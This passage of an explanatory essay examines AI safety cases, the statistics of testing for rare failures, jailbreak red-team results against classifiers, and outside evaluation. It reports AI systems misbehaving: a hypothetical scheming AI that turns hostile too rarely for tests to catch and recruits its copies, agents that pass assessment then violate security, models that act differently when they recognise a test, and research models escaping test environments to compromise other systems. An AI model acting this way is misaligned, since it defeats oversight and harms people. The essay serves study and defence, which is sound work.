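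Suppose a company says its chatbot cannot help anyone make a biological weapon because it failed every test task, even after training on similar ones. If the risk case shows that the training was too weak to bring out the chatbot's abilities, the company's argument loses a premise and needs repair. If the risk case describes a route to a weapon that the tests did not cover, the company has to extend its argument. But if the risk case raises only the possibility that somebody could invent better scaffolding next year, the company cannot disprove it, so the reviewer has to judge how likely it is.

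Clymer and colleagues do not say how to combine the two documents into one estimate. A simple method is to weight each by how likely it is to be right. If the safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.05%, the risk case puts it at 2%, and the reviewer gives the risk case a 10% chance of being right, then the combined estimate is

90% × 0.05% + 10% × 2% = 0.245%

The reviewer thinks the safety case is nine times as likely to be right, yet the combined estimate is more than double the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues use as an example limit. Combining estimates this way also gives critics a reason to exaggerate. If they claimed 20% and the reviewer trusted them just as much, the combined estimate would rise to about 2%. A reviewer should therefore require critics to explain each step of their argument, as the developer must.

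### What experts think of safety cases

An informal survey collected opinions from researchers who work on AI safety cases about whether the method deserves priority. It quotes email replies from only two people, Joshua Clymer and an anonymous expert, and takes its other opinions from published work. It shows what experts disagree about, but it can't be used to estimate how common each opinion is.

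The anonymous expert thought safety cases should probably be a large focus of AI governance, because developers who want to release potentially unsafe AI should have to explain why it is safe enough. Clymer preferred risk reports for now, saying that safety cases take more work and restrict development more, which makes it harder to win political support for them. The survey also quotes Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood, who thinks safety researchers focus far too much on scenarios in which people are willing to accept costly precautions.

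Greenblatt fears bias, but Clymer expects clearer thinking to be the main benefit of safety cases. Working on them led him to consider an AI that turns hostile so rarely that tests miss it and, when it does, persuades its other copies to turn hostile too. He concluded that developers may need a mix of AI models that do not share the same faults.

Clymer and Greenblatt disagree less than they seem to about what companies could prove. Clymer thinks companies can already give high assurance against some kinds of misuse, but will not be able to do so against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years. He thinks a couple of years of careful research could make them more than 90% confident, and perhaps more than 95%, that a superintelligence was safe. They would use a trusted AI to check that a slightly stronger one was safe, then use that one to check the next,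 and so on. If each of ten steps were 99% reliable, the whole chain would be about 90% reliable. But a remaining risk of 5% to 10% is 20 to 40 times Greenblatt's ceiling, so companies would fail Greenblatt's test even if Clymer is right.

### What an unmet standard can still do

A risk estimate does not constrain a company unless there is also a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Greenblatt himself thinks AI companies probably would not pause even if they believed they were imposing a 5% chance of existential catastrophe every year. Williams and Freund expect a report that calls the risk unacceptable but still defends a release to provoke less reaction than a pause would. They would still rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it will not keep.

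A limit that a company sets for itself may not bind it, since the company can rewrite it. The limit can also distort the company's risk estimate. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic said its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic now says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. An outside body could set a limit that the company cannot rewrite, but it would need independent risk estimates to compare with that limit.

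Greenblatt argues mainly against a company pausing alone. He accepts that strong regulation or coordination could impose a pause on all the major companies, though he thinks this is unlikely to happen in time. A common rule would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of pausing, and regulators could then use a standard that nobody can meet yet to decide what to require. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators demand positive evidence that developers understand how their systems work and have adequate safeguards, rather than accept a lack of clear evidence of danger. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* acknowledges that nobody has confidently satisfied many of the assumptions its arguments need. Regulators could make those assumptions conditions for release, and researchers could work on satisfying them.

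The AI researcher Richard Ngo warns that if the law defines a good safety case as whatever satisfies the regulator, politicians can press the regulator to accept a weak one. Clymer and colleagues recommend turning guidelines into fixed requirements where possible, such as a rule that an aircraft's navigation system must locate it to within ten nautical miles at a specified reliability. A regulator can check that with instruments, but nobody yet has an equally dependable way to check whether an AI is scheming.

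## How much testing can prove about rare failures

Supporters and critics of strict standards disagree about whether any test a company could run would meet them. Enough tests can show that a failure is rare, though not that it is impossible, and the number needed is easy to calculate.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous help in a fraction p of conversations, and testers try n conversations independently of one another. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so all of them go well with probability

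(1 − p)^n

If the testers see no failure, p might be zero, or they might have been lucky. To set an upper limit, they ask how large p could be before such luck became implausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about

3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows how many clean tests it takes to rule out a given failure rate, and how many failures a day that rate would mean for a service that handles a billion requests daily.

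| Failure rate | Clean tests needed to rule it out | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 1 |

After three million clean tests, the chatbot might still give dangerous help almost 1,000 times a day. A company might accept that rate for bad advice about ladders, but even one usable plan for a biological weapon a day would be far too many.

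A company needs far more tests when a single failure would be a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues use 0.1% as an example limit on the chance of catastrophe over a deployment. To be 95% confident of meeting that limit by testing alone, a company would need to run about 3,000 times as many tests as the deployment has requests, with no failures. For one year at a billion requests a day, that is about 10^15 tests.

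### The same problem in aircraft

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the rule that airliners should have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This is less strict than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

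They asked what someone with no prior opinion should expect of a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To expect an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the engineers would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years on one computer.

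An engineer who already had good reasons for confidence would need less. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who wants an even chance of a million hours, and is willing to test for only 1,000, must more or less believe the conclusion before testing starts. A good track record does not justify that much belief. If a company's methods have produced n sufficiently reliable products out of n, and we knew nothing about the methods beforehand, the probability that they work next time is

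(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If ten out of ten products have succeeded, the chance that the next one fails is still about 8%. Even that estimate assumes the next product resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful for a new AI model with new abilities.

Fixing faults during testing improves reliability by less and less, because the common faults show up first. In one military control system, engineers had to test for almost 12 times as long in total to make the average time between failures 3.7 times as long. Every repair can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Wright studied how many failure-free tests engineers should demand after a failure has ended the previous run. This problem is particularly bad for AI developers, because retraining a model to stop one jailbreak can change its behaviour elsewhere, so earlier passing results no longer fully apply.

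At NASA, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Safety standards have not fully resolved this problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, but also acknowledges that engineers can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

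Computers have since become much cheaper, and an AI company could now afford millions of automated tests. Littlewood and Strigini revisited their paper after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They point out that the main doubt is then about the testing equipment and whatever decides if each result is correct. For a chatbot, another AI model usually judges the answers. If that model misses half of the dangerous ones, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

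### Attackers do not sample at random

The rule of three applies only if the tests resemble actual use. If a company draws its tests at random from ordinary conversations and finds no failures, it can estimate an upper bound on how often ordinary users will encounter one. That bound doesn't apply to attackers, because their conversations aren't ordinary.

Even an attacker who only guessed could win by persistence. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a failure. The chance that at least one of 100,000 attempts succeeds is

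1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ 99.995%

and the attacker should expect about ten successes. So a developer could run 30,000 clean tests, correctly conclude that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and still be almost certain to lose. Keeping this attacker's chance of success below 5% would require a rate of about 1 in 2 million per attempt, and it would take nearly 6 million clean tests to show that.

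Real attackers also learn from their failures. If exactly one of 10,000 possible prompts works, an attacker who tries them in random order will need about 5,000 attempts on average. If each refusal reveals which half of the remaining prompts contains the right one, 14 attempts are enough. Refusals seldom reveal that much, but a chatbot that explains why it refused, or answers part of the question, shows an attacker what to try next.

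Tests of dangerous abilities have the same weakness. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that if a model correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, we can expect a similar score on other questions from that set. The model may do considerably better on real attacks, which do not come from the set.

### Eight test suites

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, written by Bandana Kaur of the security firm APIsec and published in July 2026, applies this arithmetic to published tests of AI models. Kaur compares two possibilities: the model's failure rate is p, which would be too high, or it is half of that, which would be acceptable. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

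[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Suppose a reviewer initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the model then shows no failures on a test of 520 prompts. If p is 1 in 100, this result lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 7%. If p is 1 in 1,000, the probability falls only to 44%, and if p is 1 in 10,000, to 49%.

Kaur proves two theorems about where testing stops being useful. Let N be the largest number of independent tests a company can run, and let T be the factor by which a clean result must multiply the odds, such as 1/10. The boundary lies at a failure rate of about

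−2 ln(T) / N

A feasible number of clean tests is enough only for failure rates above this one, however varied the prompts are. With 100,000 tests and T set at 1/2, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000.

T should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, T is 1/100. The regulator would want 915 tests with no failures for a failure rate of 1 in 100, and about 92,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

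Kaur compares eight existing test suites with these requirements. The best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, and the largest, a part of SafetyBench, has 2,100. The table gives the chance that a model with the failure rate on the left passes without a single failure.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
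| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | below 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | below 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. Even the largest would have to be 14 times bigger to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur therefore concludes that safety benchmarks work for common failures, but that developers should stop citing them as evidence about rare ones.

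"Adequate" here means only that a suite has enough prompts. The calculation uses the number of prompts in each suite and assumed failure rates, and ignores what the suite tests. XSTest, for example, uses 250 harmless prompts to measure whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz.

Test writers also tend to produce many versions of the same idea, so 520 prompts may provide much less information than 520 independent ones. Kaur gives a standard correction. If prompts come in families of m, and ρ measures how strongly results within a family go together, the effective number of tests is

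n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

520 prompts in families of ten, with a modest correlation of ρ = 0.1 within each family, provide about as much evidence as 274 independent prompts. That is fewer than the 299 needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, so even conclusions about common failures depend on how varied the prompts are.

Developers seldom publish enough data to make this correction. Anthropic reported four bad results on 328 prompts for Claude 2, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers cannot work out what share of the 1,640 responses was bad, which is the figure that matters to users.

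The benchmark prompts also differ from real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This may not matter for a test of resistance to attack, since attackers' prompts are unusual too. But nobody can check whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because no large public collection of them exists.

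Kaur shows that a failure can count in a model's favour, which may surprise supporters of the survive-every-attack standard. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 100 should fail about five times in 520 tests, and one with half that rate should fail two or three times. A single failure in 520 tests is therefore evidence for the lower rate. This holds only when the developer makes a claim about the failure rate, not when it claims that the model can never fail.

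### Concluding that a dangerous ability is absent

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn the question into a formal test. A regulator sets a threshold, such as a success rate of 1 in 10,000 on a dangerous task. Testers make n independent attempts, count the successes, and check whether the result is strong enough to conclude that the true rate is below the threshold.

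If the model succeeds once in n attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 47,000 attempts instead of 30,000 to meet a threshold of 1 in 10,000. A claim about a rate can therefore still hold after a successful attack if the developer runs a bigger test.

Developers usually test for several dangerous abilities, which gives them several chances to be falsely reassured. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two standard corrections for this. Under the simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, a developer who tests for ten abilities and wants an overall error rate of 5% must hold the error rate for each to 0.5%. For a threshold of 1 in 10,000, that raises the required number of clean attempts per ability from 30,000 to about 53,000.

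Testers can also save effort with a sequential test, in which they update the evidence after every attempt and stop as soon as it is strong enough either way. When the ability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average than a test of fixed size with the same guarantees. However, a sequential test cannot clear a model with fewer clean attempts than the rule of three requires. A tester who stopped after 18,000 clean attempts would wrongly clear a model with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 about one time in six. The saving must therefore be relative to fixed tests that were larger than the minimum, for example because they allowed for a few successes.

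Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support their negative findings at the thresholds their policy claims implied. In those cases, the developers had not shown that the dangerous abilities were absent, though this does not mean the models had them.

### A procedure that approved nothing

A tester who approves nothing will never approve a dangerous system. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) reports a simulation in which this happened unintentionally. In each of 31,000 episodes, an assessor with a limited budget examined 16 suspected attack mechanisms, three of which were real if the system was compromised. Clearing a suspect required at least 23 tests, but the assessor never ran more than 13 on any of them, so it never cleared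 any.

In 496,000 decisions, the assessor correctly identified an attack mechanism 23,350 times and left the other 472,650 cases unresolved. Because it never cleared anything, it never gave false assurance, but it also failed the requirement, set in advance, to approve at least 80% of clean systems.

Singh concludes that nobody should compare assessment methods without fixing how often each must approve a safe system. The same requirement applies to the survive-every-attack standard. If no safe system could pass, then failing is no evidence that a system is dangerous, and a regulator would need a different test to tell good chatbots from bad ones.

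Reliably approving safe systems takes a lot of evidence when unsafe ones are only slightly worse. In another of Singh's simulations, two robots normally came too close to each other in 45% of episodes. Suppose a test must approve normal pairs 95% of the time and worse pairs less than 1% of the time. The test needs at least 56 trials on average if the worse pairs' rate is 20 percentage points higher, and almost 23,000 if it is one point higher. Singh's limit was 40 trials.

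### An attacker who waits

More testing does not help at all against an attacker who behaves well until the test is over. Singh puts a number on the damage. Suppose that after approval a system will carry out H tasks without inspection. Failures normally occur at rate c, but an attacker can raise this to v. If the test approves normal systems with probability a, an attacker who stays quiet until approval can cause at least

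H × (v − c) × a

extra failures on average. With 1,000 tasks, a failure rate that rises from 1% to 50%, and a 95% chance of approval, that comes to about 465. The number of tests does not appear in the formula, so a longer test with the same chance of approval leaves the damage unchanged.

Singh tried this on AI agents doing tasks for a simulated bank. All 48 systems passed their assessment. Afterwards, the attack caused security violations in 96 of 192 tasks, compared with none in 191 tasks without it. Singh had installed the attacks, so the experiment shows what a patient attacker could do but doesn't measure how often one will appear. The attacker was an outside program interfering with the agent, but a scheming AI that could tell when its assessment had ended would pose the same problem.

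### Ways past the limits

These limits apply to testers who only count a system's failures without looking inside it. Testers who know something about the system can do better.

Testers can reduce the number of tests they need by searching where failures are likely. Suppose a chatbot could give dangerous biological help only in conversations about pathogens, and that these are 1 in 1,000 of all conversations. A failure rate of 1 in a million overall is then 1 in 1,000 among conversations about pathogens, so testing 3,000 of those without a failure is as strong evidence as testing 3 million random conversations without one. This only holds if the failures occur nowhere else, and an attacker may disguise a question about pathogens as something harmless. Testers can also count near misses, such as answers that stop one step short of being dangerous. Near misses are more common than real failures,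 so measuring their rate takes fewer tests, but someone has to show how often a near miss leads to a real failure.

A skilled red team may provide as much evidence as thousands of passive prompts. Kaur imagines one that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If this red team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from passive prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A red team that also breaks 90% of unsafe models but breaks 85% of acceptable ones provides far less evidence.

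To use this argument, a developer must measure the red team's success rate, for instance by having it attack a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports this rate. Also, when an expert tries 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, the attempts are not independent, so the whole campaign counts as one trial.

For weak models, a margin of safety can provide assurance that a large number of tests cannot. Just as engineers test a bridge with loads heavier than any it will carry, testers can check whether a model fails at tasks much easier than the dangerous one. Clymer and colleagues mention GPT-2, which is so limited that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The margin shrinks as models improve, and UK AISI says confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

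Independent layers of defence would reduce the testing needed to show that failures are rare. A developer could test each of three filters about 300 times without a miss to support the claim that each misses at most 1 in 100 dangerous requests. If the filters failed independently, together they would miss at most 1 in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose each filter misses 90% of the hardest 1% of dangerous requests and 0.1% of the rest. Each still misses about 1 in 100 overall, but about 1 in 137 requests gets past all three. An attacker who sends only the hardest requests gets through 73% of the time.

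A better design pairs a complicated system with a backup so simple that it may have no faults at all. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how such a structure makes the calculation easy. The chance that both fail on a given occasion is at most

(chance that the main system fails) × (chance that the backup has any fault)

If the main system fails once in 10,000 uses and engineers are 99% sure that the backup is faultless, the chance that both fail on a given use is at most 1 in a million. Engineers don't have to assume that two flawed programs fail independently, because a faultless backup never fails. They do need separate grounds for trusting each part. A language model is far too complicated to be the backup, but a short program that limits what an AI agent may do could be, especially now that AI can help prove such programs correct.

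Companies can also keep monitoring their AI systems after release, which is the main remedy for an attacker who waits until then to strike. In Singh's simulated bank, a monitor that permanently shut down suspicious agents cut violations from 12 to 3.8 per run of up to 24 tasks, and it raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack. Part of this drop occurred because the agents did only about half as many tasks. The violation rate per task fell from 50% to about 31%. A monitor that acts only after several violations can't prevent a catastrophe if the first violation causes one.

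The last option is to avoid depending on extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed more safety had to get it from separate mechanisms. For AI, these might be physical limits on a robot, or checks by the companies that sell DNA. If such barriers would stop most of the harm from a chatbot's failures, its developer might need to show only a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. That would take 30,000 good tests, which the developer could easily run.

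## What it shows when a red team succeeds or fails

Much of the evidence about AI safeguards comes from people who try to break them rather than from random tests. In February 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude online behind classifiers, filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers. For a week it invited the public to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), all 339 participants got past the first question and four got past all eight. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden requests.

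### What a success refutes

Whether the classifiers failed depends on what Anthropic claimed they would do. If it had claimed that they would block every dangerous answer, all 339 people would have refuted it. Four people refuted the claim that nobody could get all eight answers, and one refuted the claim that no universal jailbreak existed.

The trial didn't test the claim that a novice could not get enough help to build a weapon before Anthropic noticed, so the result doesn't refute it. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and let participants use an automated grader to check whether each answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to learn whether they were detailed enough, and Anthropic could meanwhile investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

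A successful attack refutes only the claim it contradicts, and it may help the attacker less than it seems to, because a jailbreak can make the model less capable. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in 2026, some jailbreaks cut the model's score on a set of PhD-level science questions from 74% to as little as 32%. The loss varied between jailbreaks, and Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

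A successful attack can also discredit earlier tests. If an outsider breaks a system in an afternoon after the developer's red team failed to break it in a month, reviewers should doubt that team's other clean results too.

### A failure is evidence about the search

Before the public trial, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak for a prototype of the classifiers. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. The two results concern different systems, because the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical and the public trial used a later version.

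Even so, the results are compatible. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a success are consistent with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, and the public found one in about 3,700 hours, which is a lower rate. But this calculation wrongly treats all hours as equal. Participants in the first test averaged about 16 hours each, so the test was weak evidence of what one determined person could do in three months of full-time work.

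A failed attack supports a safety case only if the search was at least as good as the attacks that the case covers. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a developer should recruit, pay and equip a red team. Their advice and Anthropic's experience suggest that a report of a clean result should state at least six things:

- Skill: who the testers were and what they had broken before. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of evading safeguards and add a public bounty to get a wider range of approaches.
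- Hours: the total, and the most that any one person spent.
- Access: whether testers could send any input, knew as much about the safeguards as attackers would, and could buy whatever attackers could buy.
- Incentives: Clymer and colleagues suggest a wage plus a bonus for breaking the safeguards. Testers should own no shares in the company, since they would then profit from a release.
- Stopping rule: when the test was due to end, and why. In the public trial nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, and four people did in the last two. A five-day trial would have produced a clean result.
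- Scope: which harms and routes of attack the testers left out. The public trial covered chemical weapons, so it provides little evidence about cyberattacks.

Readers also need to know how the testers decided whether an attack had worked, because a grader can miss real successes. Anthropic's automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and regrading would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of them.

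### The record so far

Two other organisations have published comparable figures. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures how long the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. The table combines these results with Anthropic's.

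| System | Effort | Universal jailbreak found? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with prototype classifiers | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No |
| Claude with improved classifiers, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Yes, one |
| Claude with second-generation classifiers, 2026 | 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | No, but one high-risk vulnerability |
| An unnamed leading model | 10 minutes of expert time | Yes |
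| Another, released six months later | Over 7 hours of expert time | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026 | Under $300 each | Yes, for both |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Up to about $14,000 | No |

Anthropic's second-generation classifiers have the best record of its three versions, but the missing universal jailbreak is weak evidence that they are stronger. Suppose they were no better than the version the public attacked, which failed once in 3,700 hours. The chance of getting through 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak would then be

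e^(−1,700/3,700) ≈ 63%

The definition of success was also narrow. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers counted an attack as universal only if it got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The rate of serious vulnerabilities is better evidence of improvement. At one in 198,000 attempts, it was the lowest Anthropic had measured for any technique. The new classifiers also refuse only 0.05% of harmless requests and add about 1% to computing costs, whereas the earlier version added 23.7%. A company is more likely to keep a safeguard running if it is cheap and customers rarely notice it.

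The UK institute's experts needed about 40 times as long to break the later of the two models. However, that comparison covers biological misuse, which companies defend most heavily. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies (2025) said that breaking a model took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and that models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

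More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The UK AI Security Institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. One company's good result therefore gives little support to another company's safety case, or a good result on biology to the same company's case on cyberattacks.

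By the end of 2025 the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. All of them, including the one that took 40 times as long to break, would fail the survive-every-attack standard on its strictest reading. A regulator who wanted companies to improve their safeguards would do better to measure how much effort it takes to break them. The institute expects safeguards mainly to delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and easy to get, so that others can prepare.

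The FAR.AI figures differ widely between companies. Grok's weakest area cost only $24 to break. FAR.AI found no way to break the two best models for up to $14,000, and nobody knows how much more an attacker would have to spend. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with less than $30,000, so a safety case about novices would need a search that went about twice as far as FAR.AI's.

### From effort to risk

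The need for seven hours of expert work would probably deter a prankster more than a terrorist. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to estimate harm from such figures. In their example, a hypothetical developer claims that its AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from one type of misuse above a stated threshold. The threat model covers novices who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

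Experts first write a set of requests that such a person would need to make. Each member of the red team then tries to get them answered, which gives a curve of requests answered against hours spent. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them and, instead of banning them, adds to their hours the time that a second red team needed to get a new account.

Next, the developer estimates how many people will try. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the damage from each success, f(t) the distribution of how long people persist, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected harm per year is

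a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer works this out for a world without its AI and for a world with the protected AI. The difference is the harm the AI adds. Safeguards reduce that harm by changing p(t). If r requests would take time r/Q without safeguards, and evading the safeguards takes an extra E(r), then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In other words, attackers reach the same chance of success later, and some give up before they get there.

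Suppose 20 people a year make an attempt. Ten give up after one month, six after three months, three after six months and one after a year. For simplicity, assume that each has no chance of success until they have done a certain amount of work, and a 5% chance after that.

| | Work needed | People who persist | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 9 months | 1 | 0.05 |
| Unprotected AI | 2 months | 10 | 0.5 |
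| Protected AI | 4 months | 4 | 0.2 |

The unprotected AI adds 0.45 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.15, so the safeguards remove two-thirds of the added risk. They do this by making the work take each attacker two months longer. If a novice could find one universal jailbreak in 70 hours and use it from then on, the work would rise only from two months to about two and a half. All ten people would still persist, so the safeguards would remove none of the added risk.

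Fixing jailbreaks therefore matters as much as whether the red team finds one in the first place. If the developer finds and fixes each jailbreak quickly, attackers have to keep searching for new ones. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets. The red team keeps attacking after release, and if the estimated risk is on track to reach the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

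To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still had months of work to do. A month would be far too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days, and they leave such cases as an open problem.

When a red team succeeds, the developer updates the curve and recalculates the risk. But the result depends on highly uncertain numbers, such as how many people will try and how long they will persist, though a developer can choose cautious values. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model and say that some of its assumptions are false. The model assumes that a new jailbreak does not change the number of attempts. If news of the jailbreak tripled the attempts, the expected harm would triple too. The safety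 case also leaves out skilled attackers, who need a separate argument.

### Who should do the searching

Developers have the advantage of owning the model, knowing how its safeguards work and having the resources to test it for months. Giving outsiders deep access can also be dangerous. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, addresses the risks of theft, tampering and adversaries using models as weapons.

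Outside testers have accidents too. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken action against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that let the institute resume most testing around the start of October.

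Leaving the search to developers is a problem because they profit from finding nothing, and outsiders often cannot check what they report. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

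Developers say they welcome outside testing, within limits. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives it a "critical role" in safety. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, is more guarded and recommends such tests "where appropriate".

Outside testers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Government testers can have the same problem. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, someone who helped set up the US government's AI safety effort in 2023 recalls that its testers had neither the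 funding nor the access to work inside the leading companies.

More time would not solve everything, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need to examine a model's internals as well as its answers. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The differences were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. A developer's own staff might therefore see better behaviour than the public does.

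Outsiders are not always independent either. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish and access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because evaluators would come to see the staff as colleagues. Anthropic could also remove sensitive or proprietary information, though not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

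Evaluators, including those in government, also face political pressure. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office.

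In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, Gabriel Alfour, who campaigns against the development of superintelligence, raises the more basic objection that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. A company can then treat outsiders' failure to find a danger as permission to go ahead, which is a real risk when the outsiders had four days and the company had a year. But a regulator could keep outside tests and still leave the burden on the developer, who would have to pay for a search good enough to support its claim. A short outside test that found nothing would then count as a gap in the evidence.

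Outsiders could then spend their limited time checking the developer's work and trying attacks the developer had overlooked. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* suggests a similar division of labour, in which companies report most of the facts and outsiders analyse them, much as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's account of its own risks. This works only if outsiders can check enough of those facts to know whether to trust the rest.

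### Checking which system the testers attacked

Outsiders need to check whether the company released the same system that the red team tested. Companies often keep training a model until shortly before release, and a small change to a filter can invalidate a good result. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that companies hand over a version extremely similar to the final one at least a week before release, but says this is difficult to verify.

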